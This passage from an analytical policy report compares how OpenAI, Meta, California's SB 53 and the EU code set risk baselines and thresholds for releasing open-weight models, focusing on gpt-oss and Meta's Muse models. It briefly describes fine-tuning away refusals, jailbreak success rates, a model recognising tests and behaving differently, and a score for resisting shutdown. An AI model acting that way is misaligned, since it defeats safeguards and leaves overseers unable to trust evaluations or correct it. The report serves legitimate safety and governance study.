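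OpenAI again uses a moving baseline when it decides on safeguards. Its advisory group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The exception described in the previous section also lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards when another developer's are weaker.

OpenAI can do this only if the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This condition applies to each adjustment separately, so a series of small adjustments could each meet it. But OpenAI must announce each adjustment, so outsiders could at least count them.

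For an open-weight release, the exception would matter less than the threshold itself, because publishing the weights already leaves few safeguards to relax.

A company can still weaken a fixed baseline by changing its date. Suppose the developers in the example reset their baseline after every second release. The measured rise would reach 4 points, return to zero and reach 4 points again, without ever passing 5. To prevent this, a company would need to explain each change of date and report its models against both the old and new baselines.

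A 2021 baseline is also hard to reproduce. Evaluators can block AI tools for a control group, but they can't give it the internet of 2021, because search results, websites and scientific papers have changed since then. In practice they would probably use today's internet without AI, which is a slightly different baseline.

### California's exclusion of other models

California adopted a baseline of this kind in SB 53, its September 2025 law on frontier AI. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can already get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are the large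 general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products.

Excluding other models from the baseline answers the objection that a rule without a baseline would condemn textbooks. A model's output doesn't count if a textbook has the same facts, but it does if the only other source is a competitor's model. New releases therefore can't raise the baseline, no matter how many there are or who publishes them.

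This baseline allows for progress outside AI, which a fixed date does not. Suppose a new laboratory manual lets 4% of people succeed without a model, but adds nothing for people who already have a model. The third release, at 7%, would be only 3 points above the baseline and would pass. The fifth, at 11%, would be the first to exceed the 5-point limit. This seems right if the manual is available to everyone and nobody can withdraw it.

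The exclusion has two difficulties. People post a great deal of AI-written text online, so a web page might count as a source "other than a foundation model" even if a model wrote it. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that corrects a user's failed experiment or runs a cyberattack gives help that a library can't, so evaluators would still have to decide how much that help adds.

SB 53 also doesn't tell companies when to withhold a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fines make vague thresholds more attractive to a company, because nobody can easily prove that it crossed one.

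### A ceiling for open weights

An absolute ceiling avoids arguments over baselines, and the Berkeley researchers suggest one for open models. They observe that Anthropic had set its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at human expert ability, and recommend a threshold well below that for open weights, for example halfway to expert level. They want a margin of safety because virtually all safeguards are unreliable and users can remove them by fine-tuning. For the same reason, they think some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards.

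The proposal is harder to apply than to state, because "halfway to expert level" could mean half of an expert's score on a written test, half of an expert's success rate in a laboratory, or the midpoint between a novice and an expert. If experts succeed 60% of the time and novices 20%, half of the experts' rate is 30% and the midpoint is 40%. A model at 35% would reach the first threshold but not the second.

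How many models the ceiling blocks also depends on the task. It would block nearly every new general-purpose model, including some weaker than those already public, if the task is a written test that open models already pass at expert level, but it might block none if the task is a practical one that few experts can complete.

A ceiling on risk, rather than ability, would have to take defences into account. The *International AI Safety Report* pointed out in 2025 that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improved. Tse and colleagues build this into their open-weight framework, in which a release crosses the threshold when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another.

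Suppose companies that make DNA to order start screening their customers, and this halves every success rate in the example. Attackers using the tenth model would then have a 10.5% chance of success instead of 21%, and a ceiling of 10% would stop only the last release instead of the last six. A company therefore has good reason to raise an ability threshold after defences improve, but little reason to raise it just because it expects them to. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold, which could lead them to tighten the limit or loosen it.

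### The EU's reference models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes more limited use of comparisons between models. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" only if the model poses no materially greater risk than a reference model that itself counts as safe. The company can then do less to assess the new model, and may, for example, skip evaluation by independent outsiders.

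The EU rule requires the company to compare its new model with a safe one. Meta's definition of "uniquely enabling" has no such requirement, so a dangerous model elsewhere can make a new one look less important. The EU rule is also close to GAMAB because it allows no material increase in risk. In the example, the second model raises the success rate from 3% to 5%, so it probably wouldn't qualify by comparison with the first, and the company would have to assess it in full.

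OpenAI has signed the code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary the code requires. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside it, including where OpenAI's own practices go further than the law. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it never took on the reference-model rule.

### How twelve companies define tolerable risk

The *International AI Safety Report* had called for a stable limit on tolerable risk to be set before models were compared. By the end of 2025, no major developer had clearly set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many based on practices in aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

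All twelve companies, including Meta, scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The researchers found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. They argue that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. Meta's "significant uplift" sets no such limit, so Meta could accept 2 points of uplift one year and 4 the next without changing its text.

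The researchers also noticed that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the whole industry. The ten releases show how that could happen even if every company follows its own rules.

Low scores don't prove that a company behaves recklessly, because SaferAI's researchers scored what the documents promise, which may differ from what companies do. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they were comparing a young industry with much older ones. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 54% overall and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Meta's vagueness about tolerable risk was therefore normal for the industry, but Meta was applying it to open-weight models, which it couldn't take back.

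### When a fixed baseline blocks a harmless release

Defenders of marginal risk have a good argument against fixing the baseline at the tools of 2021. Suppose the ten models are already public and a developer finishes an eleventh that is exactly as helpful to attackers as the tenth. The success rate is 21% with or without it. A rule with a 2021 baseline would still require the developer to withhold the new model, because 21% is 20 points above that baseline. This would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model without hindering attackers.

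The rule could even block a safer model. Suppose the developer removed hazardous biology texts from the eleventh model's training data, so that attackers using it succeed only 15% of the time. That rate is 14 points above the original baseline, so the model would have to stay private, while the more dangerous tenth model remained available to everyone. Once other companies' models have passed a fixed limit, the limit can no longer be used to tell which releases make things worse.

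But the reply applies only to the eleventh model, not to the first ten, which are the subject of the objection. If every developer had used the fixed baseline, the third model would have stayed private and nobody would have had to decide about the eleventh. If only one developer uses it, the others may release models with the same abilities anyway, perhaps a few months later. A fixed baseline is therefore much easier to justify as a rule for the whole industry than as one company's policy.

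A company could still combine the two approaches. It would use a fixed baseline to decide which models are dangerous, and publish a model above the limit only if another developer had already released a comparable open model and its own added no further risk. In the example, it would withhold the third model if that model were the first to reach that level. It could publish the eleventh, unless that model raised the success rate to 23%.

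This wouldn't stop other developers from continuing to raise the level, or the company from following each time. But the company would have to admit that its model was above the limit and name the other model that justified the release, and outsiders could then test the claim. Under Meta's 2025 rules, the same release could simply be classified as moderate risk.

### What evidence would decide

The most useful evidence would come from repeating one trial with each generation of models, using the same task and type of participant and always including a group that works without AI. If the gap between the groups stayed close to zero, the cumulative argument would be weak for that task. If the gap kept growing while the difference between successive models remained too small to detect, comparing each new model only with the one before it would miss a real increase.

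The trial by Hong and colleagues could be the first in such a series. Because its control group had no AI, it measured the total benefit of models to novices by mid-2025, not just the newest model's contribution. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, so the trial provides no evidence that small increases had already added up to a large one.

The trial doesn't rule out a real increase either, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed one. When a confidence interval overlaps the threshold, the Berkeley researchers recommend collecting a larger sample before deciding that a model is below it. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and its result provides little evidence about skilled attackers.

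A series of trials would show how much risk had accumulated, but not whether one company would have prevented it by withholding its models. To find that out, researchers would need to know how soon another developer publishes an equivalent after a company withholds a model, and whether people who misuse open models move to each new release or stay with older ones. A company that keeps to a fixed baseline gives up a lot for a short delay if equivalents usually appear within weeks, but a delay of a year or two gives governments and companies time to improve defences before attackers get the model.

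## August 2025: OpenAI compares its open model with those already released

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers had first tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, and how much danger this would add beyond that of the open models people could already download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and say that these contributed to the decision to publish. The paper is a public record of how OpenAI used this counterfactual comparison in a release decision, and Meta published no equivalent for Llama 4.

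Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI thought this was the wrong test because attackers can alter a model after downloading it. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further to estimate the most it could do in biology and cybersecurity once an attacker had removed its refusals. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

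### Why the comparison counted for more

Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to "differential harm" (roughly what others call marginal risk) than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer cannot meaningfully intervene once an open model is released.

OpenAI doesn't explain the reasoning further, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct. The main decision with open weights is whether to publish them, so it makes sense to ask what publishing would change.

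But the same fact can also support a stricter standard, such as the lower absolute threshold that the Berkeley researchers recommended for open models. OpenAI assessed both how dangerous its model was and how much it added to the risk from open models already released.

### Two questions and their answers

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) treats two questions separately. It concludes that an attacker could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High is the threshold with the 2021 baseline. The card also concludes that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

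For the first question, OpenAI compared the altered model with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had already judged below High. For the second, the comparison was with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the altered gpt-oss-120b did on four written biology tests.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the three open models |
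|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% or 80%, depending on the measure | Above the first, below the second | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
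| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on the second test. In the paper's text, gpt-oss-120b is one point ahead of o3, but the model card puts o3 first, and Zhang gives o3 a 1.2-point lead. The difference is too small to affect either answer.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the altered model did about as well as o3, and it scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. A gap of that size is hard to interpret. SecureBio's virology test, for example, had 101 questions. By the standard formula, a score near 50% on a single run of a test that long has a margin of error of about 10 points.

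In cybersecurity, the altered model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated network in five scenarios, and no model completed any of them without help. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

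OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed this evidence and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area. On the second question, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance what open models could do.

### How far below High the model was

Although gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it could still have been close to the High threshold in biology, because o3 was already close to it, according to METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods. o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on published laboratory procedures. In July OpenAI had also treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on the model still being well short of experts at finding mistakes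 in laboratory work.

The worst-case estimate may also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. They did not try restoring the texts about dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, although an attacker might. But the filtering seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same filtering. Casper and colleagues count this as a case in which filtering failed, whereas in other research it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

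Someone other than OpenAI's assumed attacker might also make the model more dangerous. METR mentions a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on, a case that OpenAI's threat model excluded.

### Which finding the release depended on

The release depended mainly on the finding that gpt-oss had not reached High. In a later account of its work with outside testers, OpenAI described whether the model had reached High as the "core safety question". In the model card, OpenAI presents the comparison with other open models as one it chose to make even if gpt-oss did not reach High.

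The comparison was therefore an extra check on a model that had already passed the main one. Because the model was below the High threshold, OpenAI didn't need a good result to justify an exception to that threshold, though a bad one could have given it a reason to hold the model back. The company doesn't say what it would have done if the two checks had given different results.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, the second finding could have been enough to allow release. The existence of comparable open models would have ruled out a critical rating for gpt-oss and could have allowed a moderate one, even if all the models, including gpt-oss, were far more dangerous. OpenAI would detect that danger with its first question, which uses a fixed baseline.

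Wallace and colleagues ended their first abstract by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the later abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, they say instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited. A reader who saw only the later abstract might think the comparison was conclusive.

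### The effect of choosing these rivals

The answer to the second question changed while OpenAI was working on it. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added both to the comparison. It concluded that these two were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly improve on what open models could already do in biology.

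Without the two newest rival models, gpt-oss would probably have looked like more of an advance. Wallace and colleagues described only one rival, Kimi K2, as comparable on the test of knowledge that is rarely written down. SecureBio had finished its analysis before the two models came out, so it compared gpt-oss only with the weaker baseline of earlier models. The release of other capable models could lower the added risk from gpt-oss without any change to gpt-oss itself.

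It would have been strange for OpenAI to ignore two strong models that anyone could download, so comparing its model with them doesn't mean it was looking for a convenient answer.

For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by defeating the public version's safeguards. This comparison measures capability, but it doesn't measure what gpt-oss added to attackers' options, because the public o3 kept its safeguards.

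### Unequal preparation

OpenAI trained its own model further but tested the three open rivals without further training. On its own biology tests, it also gave the further-trained gpt-oss web access, which the rivals did not have. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model.

The result of a comparison can depend on which models evaluators train further. Suppose a new model scores 50% as released and 60% after further training, while a rival scores 55% and 65%. The new model is 5 points behind if evaluators train both or neither, 5 points ahead if they train only the new one, and 15 points behind if they train only the rival.

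Wallace and colleagues point out that OpenAI's choice probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. That strengthens the finding that the release added little. OpenAI also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without web access, to the unaltered rivals, and on most of the tests at least one rival scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

A company more eager to release its model could do the reverse and test its own model less thoroughly than the others, and a reader who saw only the final scores would not notice. A comparison like this counts as evidence only if the developer reports how it prepared each model, as OpenAI did.

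Even with equal preparation, test scores leave out much of what determines added risk. Wallace and colleagues concede that they ignored how easy each model is to run or fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB, so more people might be able to use them than a rival with similar scores. But the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 78% of short factual questions wrong in one test without web access, which could make it less useful to an attacker who can't tell when it is wrong.

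### Whether anyone had assessed the rivals

Wallace and colleagues do not say whether the developers of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking estimated the worst an attacker could do with these models before releasing them. Whether they did is irrelevant to the narrow question of what gpt-oss added, because attackers could download the three models either way.

OpenAI's tests roughly estimated the most an attacker could get from gpt-oss, but not from the rival models, because OpenAI didn't train those further. One of the rivals might have reached High after the same training. This matters if a company treats a score similar to a rival's as a sign of safety. If the rival's developer had never checked for this, a second company could match that model, find no added risk and publish, and neither company would have established that its model was safe. The EU's reference-model rule guards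 against this, and OpenAI avoided relying on the rivals by separately asking whether gpt-oss itself could reach High.

### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data and a test on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the area where the model was weakest.

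METR made 17 of the recommendations and called six urgent. It considered five of the six fully implemented. In the other, it had asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen them. So although OpenAI published far more evidence than Meta had for Llama 4, outsiders could not check the finding that the release mainly depended on.

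A reviewer recommended that OpenAI measure how well attackers could do by combining closed models with an open one that answers whatever the closed models refuse. This bears directly on the choice of baseline, because it would have tested whether an open model is useful to people who already have access to better closed ones. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those questions, but it also means the tests could not show one of the main ways an open release might add risk.

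OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate the merits of publishing the weights, and its review was not an endorsement of the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

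One AI safety researcher who commented on the results at the time thought the tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models. The researcher also saw about a 25% chance that the model would turn out to have met the High threshold for biological and similar weapons.

### Open models since then

Open models have improved considerably since August 2025. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and that Kimi K2.5 had the best results on searching and browsing tasks when it came out in January 2026. These tests don't measure ability in biology or hacking, but Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

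A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison with these models would probably find that a model like gpt-oss added even less. The answer to the first question would not change. With gpt-oss, OpenAI did not face the harder case, in which a new model is above High but an equally capable open model is already public. Wallace and colleagues share the concern about a series of small advances and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

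## April to December 2026: Meta's new wording and its use

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's change log lists "substantially contribute to" as replacing "uniquely enable" as the main standard for the high and critical levels. This is slightly simplified, because in 2025 the high level depended on "significant uplift" rather than "uniquely enable".

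| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate |
| Response to critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
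| Response to high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| "Net new" outcome | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools and without general-purpose AI |
| Control group in an uplift study | May use existing AI models | May use existing AI models |

A model now substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. An attack can have several material factors, much as courts can hold several people liable for the same harm under the "substantial factor" test. A model could therefore qualify by helping with one important step, even if an equally capable model is already public. Both objections from February 2025 are much weaker against this wording. But Meta doesn't quantify "material", so its staff still have to judge how much help counts.

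### What is left of "uniquely enable"

Meta kept "uniquely enable" in half of its definition of critical. It still describes a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor", but it has dropped the clearest statement of the counterfactual test, a sentence about a scenario that "would not occur without this particular model".

The phrase now has little effect on releases. A model that is an essential factor in an attack is also a material factor, so it is at least high risk, and Meta has to reduce the risk before deploying it. Uniqueness only determines whether the model is rated critical instead, in which case Meta also restricts development.

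The other half of the definition, which covers dangers that arise before a release, could make the critical level much easier to reach. For chemical and biological risks, Meta lists theft of the weights, use inside the company and a model acting on its own. If a model without safeguards would give a small group substantial help with a weapon, a thief who copied the weights would have that model. Taken literally, the definition could therefore make almost any model that is high risk in biology critical too, unless Meta's security makes theft very unlikely. Meta has since rated a model high in this area without rating it critical, so it evidently does not read the definition that strictly.

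Meta also changed the baseline for some outcomes. Under the new "net new" condition, Meta can no longer drop an outcome from its list because a competitor's model already enables it. The cyber scenarios now have a similar baseline. In 2025 they involved attacks that cost much less than the black-market price, and they now involve attacks that cost much less, or take much less time, than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

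That last phrase is carelessly drafted. Meta defines "Frontier AI" as models it is developing itself, so on a literal reading, attackers in the comparison could still use every other company's models. Meta probably meant leading models in general.

Meta's definition of frontier AI, which used to cover only models that exceed all others, now also includes any model that probably matches one Meta has already found capable of substantially contributing to a scenario, and any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Meta therefore has to assess later models that are as dangerous as one it has already rated high.

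### The reasons Meta gave

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published a day after the date in the change log, calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". According to the announcement, the framework covers more kinds of risk and strengthens deployment decisions, and protections have to keep pace with more capable models. The announcement doesn't explain why Meta dropped "uniquely enable" as its main standard.

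In the framework, Meta promises to justify each update in its change log, but the April entry only describes what changed.

Meta does not cite criticism or California's SB 53 as its reason for the change. Critics had objected to "uniquely enable" for more than a year. SB 53 refers to models that "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, which resembles Meta's "material factor", but the similarity is not enough to show that the law caused the change.

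### Tests with fixed pass marks

In 2025 Meta said the science of evaluation was too immature to set a score at which a model became dangerous. The 2026 framework contains several scores, and none requires comparison with a rival model.

The cyber assessment begins with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine. The score is the model's chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. Meta rates the model moderate or lower if it scores below 75% in every category. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until evaluators have run harder tests.

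Allowing ten attempts makes this a fairly sensitive screen. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would reach the threshold, because 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> is about 0.75.

The harder tests are closer to real attacks. Meta gives two examples of results that would make a model high risk. In one, the model carries out an entire attack on a realistic corporate network, at least once in ten attempts, without setting off standard defences. In the other, it writes working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

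The bottleneck test, which checks whether a model can automate any single step that currently limits attackers, is the framework's most direct answer to the objection about partial help. But both of Meta's examples of a high result require the model to succeed completely, so it is unclear whether automating one step would be enough. A model also gets this test only if it passes the 75% screen. Strength in one category of challenge is enough to pass, but the simple challenges may not cover some useful abilities, such as writing convincing phishing emails.

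For chemical and biological risks, evaluators compare the model with human experts where they can. Meta gives no score for the high level, but it gives an illustrative pass mark for safeguards on BioTIER, a set of requests that includes some for information useful for developing biological weapons. To pass, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks to get around its refusals.

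These figures don't change when a competitor publishes a new model, so the objection about rising baselines doesn't apply to them. They are also lenient, since a deployment could meet the second figure even if an attack worked on 60% of the requests. Meta says it may require more if a model's abilities or deployment make it riskier.

Meta's limits for loss of control show that a fixed limit can be less strict than a comparison with other models. Once a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, Meta's illustrative criteria allow it a score of at most 50% on a test of "agentic misalignment", which covers behaviour such as resisting being shut down. Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026, scored 47.7%, just within the limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, so Muse Spark would have failed a rule that required it to be about as safe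 as those two models.

### Where other companies' models still count

The framework still refers to rival models. Meta left the definition of an uplift study almost unchanged, with a control group that may use "existing AI models". Meta also says in the introduction that its thresholds for weapons depend on "the level of uplift a model provides".

These two passages could bring back the old problem. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without AI, 40% of the time with an existing open model, and 41% of the time with Meta's new one. Meta's model is a material factor in any attack that uses it. But if Meta ran an uplift study in which the control group used the existing model, it would measure an uplift of only 1 percentage point.

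The cyber test has a similar weakness because it covers only a step that "currently" limits attackers. If another developer's model already automates that step, it may no longer limit anyone, and Meta's model could automate it too without meeting the test.

Meta also promises to publish test results for its reference class of comparable models. It describes these as "comparative context", and no rule makes them decisive. Publishing them is useful because outsiders can see whether Meta rated a model low-risk when similar models were dangerous.

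Meta treats other models as an additional danger in one respect. Its evaluators "may" study how attackers could split a task between Meta's model and others. OpenAI had declined to measure this for gpt-oss.

On balance, the new text supports assessing what a model contributes to an attack, even if attackers could have used another model. But the remaining references still allow a different judgement, so how Meta applies the definition matters as much as the definition itself.

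### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Meta loosened the responses when it widened the levels, but by less than the new labels suggest. In 2025 it could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and in 2026 it still has to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deploying the model. It must now also validate the safeguards, and it has promised to publish a preparedness report with its evaluation results and the reasons for its decision. The table of levels is vaguer about development. It lets Meta continue work on a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", although elsewhere the framework again requires moderate or lower risk.

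More importantly, Meta now assigns the level before it applies any safeguards. Its staff use a high rating to decide which safeguards to build, and the product can go ahead once those safeguards work, whereas a high rating used to mean that the product had failed. This makes it easier to use the high level honestly, because the rating has much milder consequences for the company.

However, its downside is smaller only if the safeguards work. Most of the safeguards Meta lists, such as filters, identity checks and abuse monitoring, run on a company's servers, so they don't protect downloaded weights. Fine-tuning can also remove refusal training.

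Meta recognises this problem in the framework. When it tests safeguards for an open release, it promises to consider "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". It also promises to train the model further in the dangerous areas before release, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss. Meta's 2025 framework had no such requirement.

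The BioTIER pass mark is of little use against these attackers, however high Meta sets it, because retraining can remove the behaviour the test measures.

Filtering the training data holds up better, though not completely. Meta can also give software makers early access to a model that finds security flaws, so they can fix the flaws before it releases the weights. This helps with flaws they can patch in time, but biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects people within days.

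The new rule is therefore much looser for a hosted release than for an open one when a model is high risk in biology before safeguards. To release the weights, Meta would need a safeguard that survives retraining, and researchers have not yet found one that does so reliably. If Meta applies its own description of the attackers, "deploy with mitigations" still comes close to "do not release" for that model's weights.

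### Muse Spark reaches the high level

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed publicly under the new framework. Meta used it to run its assistant, Meta AI, and did not release the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives a level for each area.

| Area | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
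| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The high rating was partly precautionary. Meta said it could not rule out that a public deployment without safeguards would materially contribute to one of its scenarios, but it didn't claim to have shown that it would.

This rating matters to the dispute because Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name in the summary. It gave all four models the same tests on bottlenecks, the obstacles that usually stop people from making or using a weapon.

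| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Open model A beat Muse Spark on the biological tests, matched it on the operational ones and scored below it on the chemical ones. Closed models also scored close to Muse Spark. On a virology test, Muse Spark scored 49.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%.

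Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have argued from such results that Muse Spark gave little uplift over a model that anyone could already download, at least in biology. It rated Muse Spark high anyway. This is good evidence that Meta did not discount the risk because a comparable model existed when it first used the new standard. It is weaker evidence of how Meta would decide under pressure, because Meta planned to host the model and a high rating didn't prevent the launch.

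The cyber rating also followed from fixed tests. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, on a single attempt. It therefore probably reached 75% within ten attempts in at least one category, which would have required the harder tests. It solved none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a demanding benchmark. Meta based the moderate rating mainly on how far these abilities fell below its thresholds, and treated refusals and monitoring as further protection.

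To reduce the chemical and biological risk to moderate, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over time. On BioTIER, the finished product refused or answered safely 98% of the time, above the 80% mark. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%, so neither would have met that mark.

Meta measured that 98% on the complete hosted system, including its filters, so it doesn't show how the weights would behave alone. Determined users can sometimes get past Meta AI's safeguards. In a more general test of disallowed requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

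The evaluations themselves are also open to some doubt, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta investigated and found an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

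Meta's first public summary had been more reassuring than the full report. Help Net Security's *Meta's Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026) relays the company's statement at launch that the model was within safe margins in every risk category. That was Meta's conclusion about the product with its safeguards. The summary omitted that the model had reached the high level without them, which is the most important finding for open weights.

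### Whether the threshold kept the weights closed

Muse Spark's risk level before safeguards was high, its safeguards depended on Meta's servers, and Meta kept the weights private, as a strict reading of the framework would have required. These facts do not establish that the model was too dangerous to publish or that the new threshold blocked an open release.

Meta didn't give this as its reason, though. In its report, Meta assesses and approves the deployment "within Meta AI". The summary doesn't separately assess an open release or say that Meta considered and rejected one. The April announcement of the framework doesn't explain why the weights are closed either. Meta may have had commercial reasons, since a company that publishes its best model also gives it to competitors.

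Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that on 23 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, defended the company's safety record by citing decisions he and Mark Zuckerberg had made, including a delay of several months to the launch of Muse. The delay is evidence that Meta was willing to postpone a product for safety. But delaying a launch is different from keeping a model's weights private, and Expansión does not connect the delay to a risk level or to open weights.

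Wang's reasons are especially relevant because the framework allows either him or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a deployment. He also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he has a strong interest in releasing models. Naming the people responsible is still an improvement on 2025, when Meta referred only to senior leadership.

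The Muse Spark decision therefore shows a threshold being reached and triggering safeguards. It doesn't show a threshold stopping an open release.

### Muse Glimmer, a small open model

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that it was Meta's first open release in more than a year. Meta compressed the model to under 20 gigabytes so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card.

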